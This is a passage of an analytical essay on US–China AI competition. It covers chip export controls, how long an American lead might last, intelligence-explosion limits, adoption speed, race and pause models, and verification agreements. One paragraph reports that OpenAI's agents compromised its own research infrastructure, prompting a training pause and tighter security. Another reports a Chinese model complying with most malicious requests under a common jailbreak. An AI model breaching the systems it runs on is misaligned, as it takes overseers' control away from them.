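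*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the more basic objection that such estimates may credit methods with gains that needed more chips. Growth models of this kind have also been tested mainly on economies growing a few per cent a year, far below the rates they are now meant to predict.

Even a real acceleration could be brief. If training has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other step too. A leader would pull ahead during the acceleration, but a follower could accelerate in the same way once its own models were good enough, and the gap might return to its earlier size.

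### How good do the follower's models need to be?

A slightly less capable AI model can be much less useful for research if it leaves more work for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. Greater efficiency gives a developer more AI labour from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model excludes shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it describes when AI can replace human researchers, not how fast overall progress would be.

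The share of the work that people must still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If people must do 20% and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most five times as fast. If people must do only 10%, the limit is ten times. A small difference between two models could therefore double the maximum speed of research, but only when AI already does most of the work.

AI has not reached that stage. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 analysis, found that frontier agents performed poorly when they had to direct a project themselves, though it leaves open whether self-improving AI needs this skill. Writing more code also does not guarantee more discoveries. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a commenter said that easier coding had let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

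For now, the 9% estimate gives a rough idea of how much better models raise researchers' productivity. A five-point gap, about the size of the one between Claude Fable 5 and K3 in July, would make American researchers about 1.5 times as productive as Chinese researchers with otherwise equal resources. A 12-point gap, the size estimated for November, would make them about 2.8 times as productive. Both figures are probably too high because they rest on the staff survey.

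The number of AI agents may matter as much as their quality. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the $216 million Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025 would pay for agents for 360 researchers and leave nothing for experiments. Running its own model costs a developer less than list price, and Z.ai has raised money since, but the comparison shows why a Chinese company with good models could still have far less AI labour.

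Chinese developers can also use American models for research. Anthropic says they already do, and its unfavourable scenario assumes that this continues. Blocking access would slow their research as well as stop distillation. They could use Chinese models instead, which in July were about four and a half months behind the best public American models, so the loss would be modest unless the gap widened or small differences in capability began to matter more.

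American developers may also have to hold back their own strongest models. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it imposed stricter security on its Astra models. The computing power assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so most of it stayed in use, but not on the models that would have extended the lead.

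## What would a lead of this length be worth, and what would the attempt cost?

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be worth most in fields that can use a new model almost at once, such as software security. It would be worth less in most of the economy, where organisations take years to change how they work. It could also give American developers time to make their systems safer, but competition among them pushes them to use that time to develop AI faster. The main drawbacks of seeking such a lead are Chinese retaliation, lost sales and greater difficulty reaching agreement with Beijing on AI safety.

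### Weeks or decades?

Anthropic says a government whose model gains a new military skill, such as finding software flaws or coordinating a swarm of drones, can field it "in weeks, not years". If so, a year's lead in models means nearly a year of military advantage. Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI that Anthropic cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine for this claim, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

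Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines more than ten general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses in almost every industry. These technologies spread slowly. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics rather than by producing dramatic new weapons. On this view, a country gains more from using a technology widely than from having it first.

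The value of a lead depends heavily on the speed of adoption, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a country takes 20 years to adopt a technology fully, at an even pace. A 12-month head start then puts it five percentage points ahead of an equally fast rival. If the rival needs 40 years, it will be 25 points behind after a decade even if both start on the same day. But if adoption takes only eight weeks, a country with a 12-month lead will finish about ten months before its rival can begin.

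Evidence from 2026 supports Anthropic's view for some kinds of work. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. AI companies have also changed their own work quickly. Anthropic, for example, handed Claude a growing share of its research within months.

Both examples come from skilled software teams, whose results are easy to check, and even such teams have to reorganise. Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. Their main job became designing the environment in which the agents worked, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. An army or a hospital system would have to make similar changes across thousands of people. Anthropic's "weeks" is therefore plausible for cyber operations, but its paper doesn't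 show that it holds for armed forces as a whole.

### What early access buys

Mythos Preview's five-month lead in writing exploits gave Firefox's developers enough time to protect the browser. An organisation that updates its systems once a year would have needed a lead of at least 12 months for the same protection, so a longer lead would most help organisations that are slow to update. They would benefit only if the AI developer gave the people who write their software access to the model.

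Anthropic also warns that a Chinese company could build such a model first and that the Communist Party could use it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that this concern has some validity, because Chinese rules might require developers to report software flaws to the government first. But a study Ding cites found it unclear whom the rules cover and doubtful that the responsible ministry could handle the volume of reports. Ding is also unconvinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, since Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected.

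### Which country would adopt AI faster?

Anthropic describes four fronts in the competition: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. It considers capability the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. Ding disputes that China would. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although Alibaba is one of the world's large cloud companies. In forthcoming research, Ding also finds that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry.

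Kyle Chan gives a more favourable picture of China in his testimony. He says Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about putting AI to work in factories, health care and government services. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and car makers are trying such robots on assembly lines. American companies still lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but they may struggle to match China's production.

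Neither set of facts measures how widely each country uses AI now. The cloud figure is about an older technology, and making robots is different from using them productively. If Ding is right, though, a gap of a few months between the best models is less dangerous than in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, because the United States would still be better at using AI. If China's manufacturing strength proves decisive, a longer lead in language models would do little to offset it.

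### Time for safety

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also points to weaker safety practices in China. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove any safeguards they have.

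How long could a leader stop to work on safety? Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this question. In the main example of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. If its own research adds a units of capability a month and learning closes a share δ of the gap G each month, the time to catch up is

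T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

If the leader supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress, δG/a is 4. With a six-month lag, δ is about 13% a month and the catch-up time, T, is about 12 months. Gan took both the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and fitted the rest of the model to them. The model therefore explains how a short lag can go with a long catch-up time, but it doesn't show that this is true of China.

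Slowing the follower adds to that time. Cutting its own research speed by a quarter, which stands in for chip controls, gives the leader another month and a half. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds almost three months. The follower learns through published methods, leaks and employees who change jobs as well as through distillation, so Anthropic's proposals would affect only part of that learning.

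A pause uses up the lead that makes it possible, and after 12 months the leader in Gan's example has no margin left. Pausing therefore conflicts with Anthropic's favourable scenario, in which the lead is still growing in 2028. A company could keep developing while it does safety research, but it would have less time to study each model before the next one arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and add that competition draws people and AI systems away from safety research.

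The model does support the claim that safety rules are hard to adopt alone. Gan tests a ceiling on risk that slows the leader in the late, dangerous stage of development. With the ceiling, the risk that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, it catches up at a high level of capability, and the worldwide risk rises from 80% to 97%. The percentages are illustrative, since the 75% is an assumption from a scenario, but the mechanism is a real reason for a government to hesitate to adopt such a rule alone.

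### The race model that Ding cites

Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and quotes *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

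Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The passage Ding quotes concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and applies when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if cutting corners matters as much as skill (μ = 1), but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if skill matters more (μ = 5). Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

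The size of the lead matters in another version, in which all teams know one another's capabilities. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could catch up only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by cutting safety. If the lead doubled to 0.4, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8.

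This result favours Anthropic's argument over Ding's. However, doubling the enmity cancels the benefit of doubling the lead, so with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is back at 0.4. Chip controls probably increase both, so in this model they make the leader more careful only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than the enmity.

The team in second place is usually another American company. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and about five points ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Slowing Moonshot would not change Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

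Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single winner and a single choice of safety level, with no regulator. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to continue. The Armstrong model is therefore more useful for identifying which factors increase the risk than for predicting how much a 12-month lead would reduce it.

### Would American companies use the time?

A second model treats competition between companies as the main reason AI development is fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that start with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering. They take 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field if they race one another, and would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. Each company hurries because it could win more of the market by arriving first,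 while the others share the danger it creates. The 18 months is again an assumption, and Gan chose the strength of the commercial incentive to match it.

The United States has no such common rule. In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

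Companies have sometimes used a lead for safety. OpenAI spent months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, when it had no close rival. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 despite much stronger competition, though it began selling the similarly capable Fable 5 two months later. These cases suggest that a long lead makes caution easier but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

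A follower may also become less careful as it falls further behind. In the laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's most recent behavior. People playing a simple game may act differently from companies or governments, but the result suggests that a longer lead could make Chinese developers more reckless even if it made American ones safer, a risk that Anthropic's argument leaves out.

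### Retaliation

On 8 September 2026, Washington accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and alleged that the Chinese government knew about it, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported, but did not specify what they would be. The ministry also called distillation a common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

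In October, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and the ministry protested again (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). In November, the ministry threatened countermeasures over the new US limits on renting chips.

These threats are credible because China's control of rare earths already helped it win the suspension of the American affiliates rule in 2025. Retaliation can therefore make the United States give up some of the controls that a long lead requires, and also harm manufacturers that use the metals.

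A similar bargain could come soon. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), just over five weeks before existing data centres must have licences under the new rental rule. Beijing could therefore raise the rule in talks about extending the truce.

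### Sales, allies and foreign users

American chipmakers have lost part of a large market. Judging from Huawei's revenue and market share, Chinese suppliers sold roughly $15 billion of AI chips in China in 2025. If American companies had kept the 90% share that Nvidia held before 2023, they would have made about $11 billion of those sales. This is only a rough estimate of the cost, because an open market would have been larger and Beijing also encourages companies to buy Chinese chips. The immediate loss is smaller if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes elsewhere, but the loss of future customers could last longer.

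Washington largely designs these limits, but they also harm its allies. A ban on servicing chipmaking machines in China would take business from Dutch and Japanese companies, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June cut off customers in allied countries without warning. The United States needs its allies' cooperation to keep lithography machines and fast memory out of China.

Some supporters of controls value them mainly for giving the United States time to win customers. *The Closing Window to Win* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that China would eventually build a competitive chip industry and recommended that Washington use the intervening years to spread American chips, software and models abroad. It also praised the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which Washington soon abandoned, for giving countries outside the closest alliances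 a reason to choose American suppliers.

Chinese models are attracting many users abroad. Chan testified in April 2026 that downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and Ding notes that the American search company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Kimi model. But downloads don't bring in much money, and Anthropic says businesses still use open-weight Chinese models less than closed frontier ones.

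Tighter chip controls would do little to stop this spread. They could make it harder for Huawei and Alibaba to build data centres abroad, because China would need more of its scarce chips at home. But customers can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, including American chips. The main ways to compete are price, reliable access and better American open models. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes officials weighing how tightly to control access to American models while trying to increase their use abroad. Strict identity checks would help control access but make it harder to increase foreign use.

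### Can Washington tighten controls and negotiate?

In 2026, the United States did both at once. Just over two weeks after the September accusations, President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They did not say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

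The same thing happened in November. The Commerce Department announced its limits on rented chips three days before the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026), but they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

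Controls evidently don't prevent the two countries from holding talks or agreeing on general principles. But nothing announced so far would limit what either country builds or let inspectors into its data centres. An agreement that did either would require much more trust.

Anthropic argues that a large lead would improve the chances of such an agreement by giving Washington more leverage. A large lead also helps in Gan's model of a mutual pause, because each country must be able to discover a secret breach and respond before the other gains an advantage. If the follower could catch up quickly, inspectors would have to find a breach sooner, and the burden of inspections might outweigh the agreement's value to either side.

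In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the agreement works only while that time exceeds about seven months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a breach that starts later succeeds faster. After nearly 19 months, inspections become too expensive. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can work |
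|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Leader would gain 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader would gain 60% | 2.9 |

The table contains evidence both for and against keeping an advantage in chips. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up too fast for any agreement to work. But a leader that expects to win an open race offers its rival poor terms, and if the agreement preserves the leader's advantage, the follower gains less from it and has more reason to cheat. The figures depend on invented values for what each country wants, so they do not establish which effect would be stronger in practice. They do show that cheap inspections matter at least as much as the size of the lead.

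Ding thinks tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if chips are later used to check that countries keep their promises. American officials could check a Chinese data centre more easily if it ran on American chips with built-in verification, but controls push China towards chips not designed in the United States. Beijing is suspicious of tracking functions in any case, as its questioning of Nvidia over the H20 showed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research.

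The leverage argument also conflicts with the goal of keeping the lead. Controls give Washington bargaining power only if it might relax them in return for something, and relaxing them would give up some of the lead. If Washington intends to keep the lead, it has little to offer, and Beijing has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Washington could avoid this problem by offering something else, such as lower tariffs or help with safety testing.

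Washington resisted regulation more than Beijing did at the two summits. In September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). China's position is partly self-interested, since a follower benefits from limits that slow the leader. But a longer lead would not produce a safety agreement if the American government did not want one.

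### Why the date matters

Whether the benefits outweigh the costs depends heavily on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the relative strength of countries. Anthropic expects this by 2028. Chinese chipmakers probably cannot replace foreign chips by then, so the controls would still be working at that point, and most of their long-term costs would come too late to affect the outcome.

If the decisive period is a decade away, chips denied to China today will hardly matter. The world's stock of computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 2026 shipment's share of the total would shrink to a sixth of its original size after two years and to about a ten-thousandth after ten. Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the share would fall to less than a fiftieth of its original size after ten years. Meanwhile, the controls' effects on Chinese chipmaking, foreign customers and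 relations with Beijing would have had ten years to build up. Ding argues on similar grounds that the benefits of controls shrink and their drawbacks grow over a longer period.

Ding doubts short timelines because he has heard since 2017 that human-level AI was two years away. A reader commented under the article that Ding had not taken the prospect of very fast improvement seriously, and progress since May has strengthened that objection. Ding's argument about adoption is stronger, because powerful models could arrive by 2028 and still take many years to transform armies and economies.

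The two dates could therefore vary from one use of AI to another. In cyber operations and AI research, where new models already change the work within months, a lead in 2027 or 2028 could matter a great deal. In manufacturing and military logistics, a 12-month advantage in 2028 may have little effect on which country is ahead in 2036. The case for strict controls is strongest if an early lead in cyber operations or AI research would let one country stay ahead in everything else.
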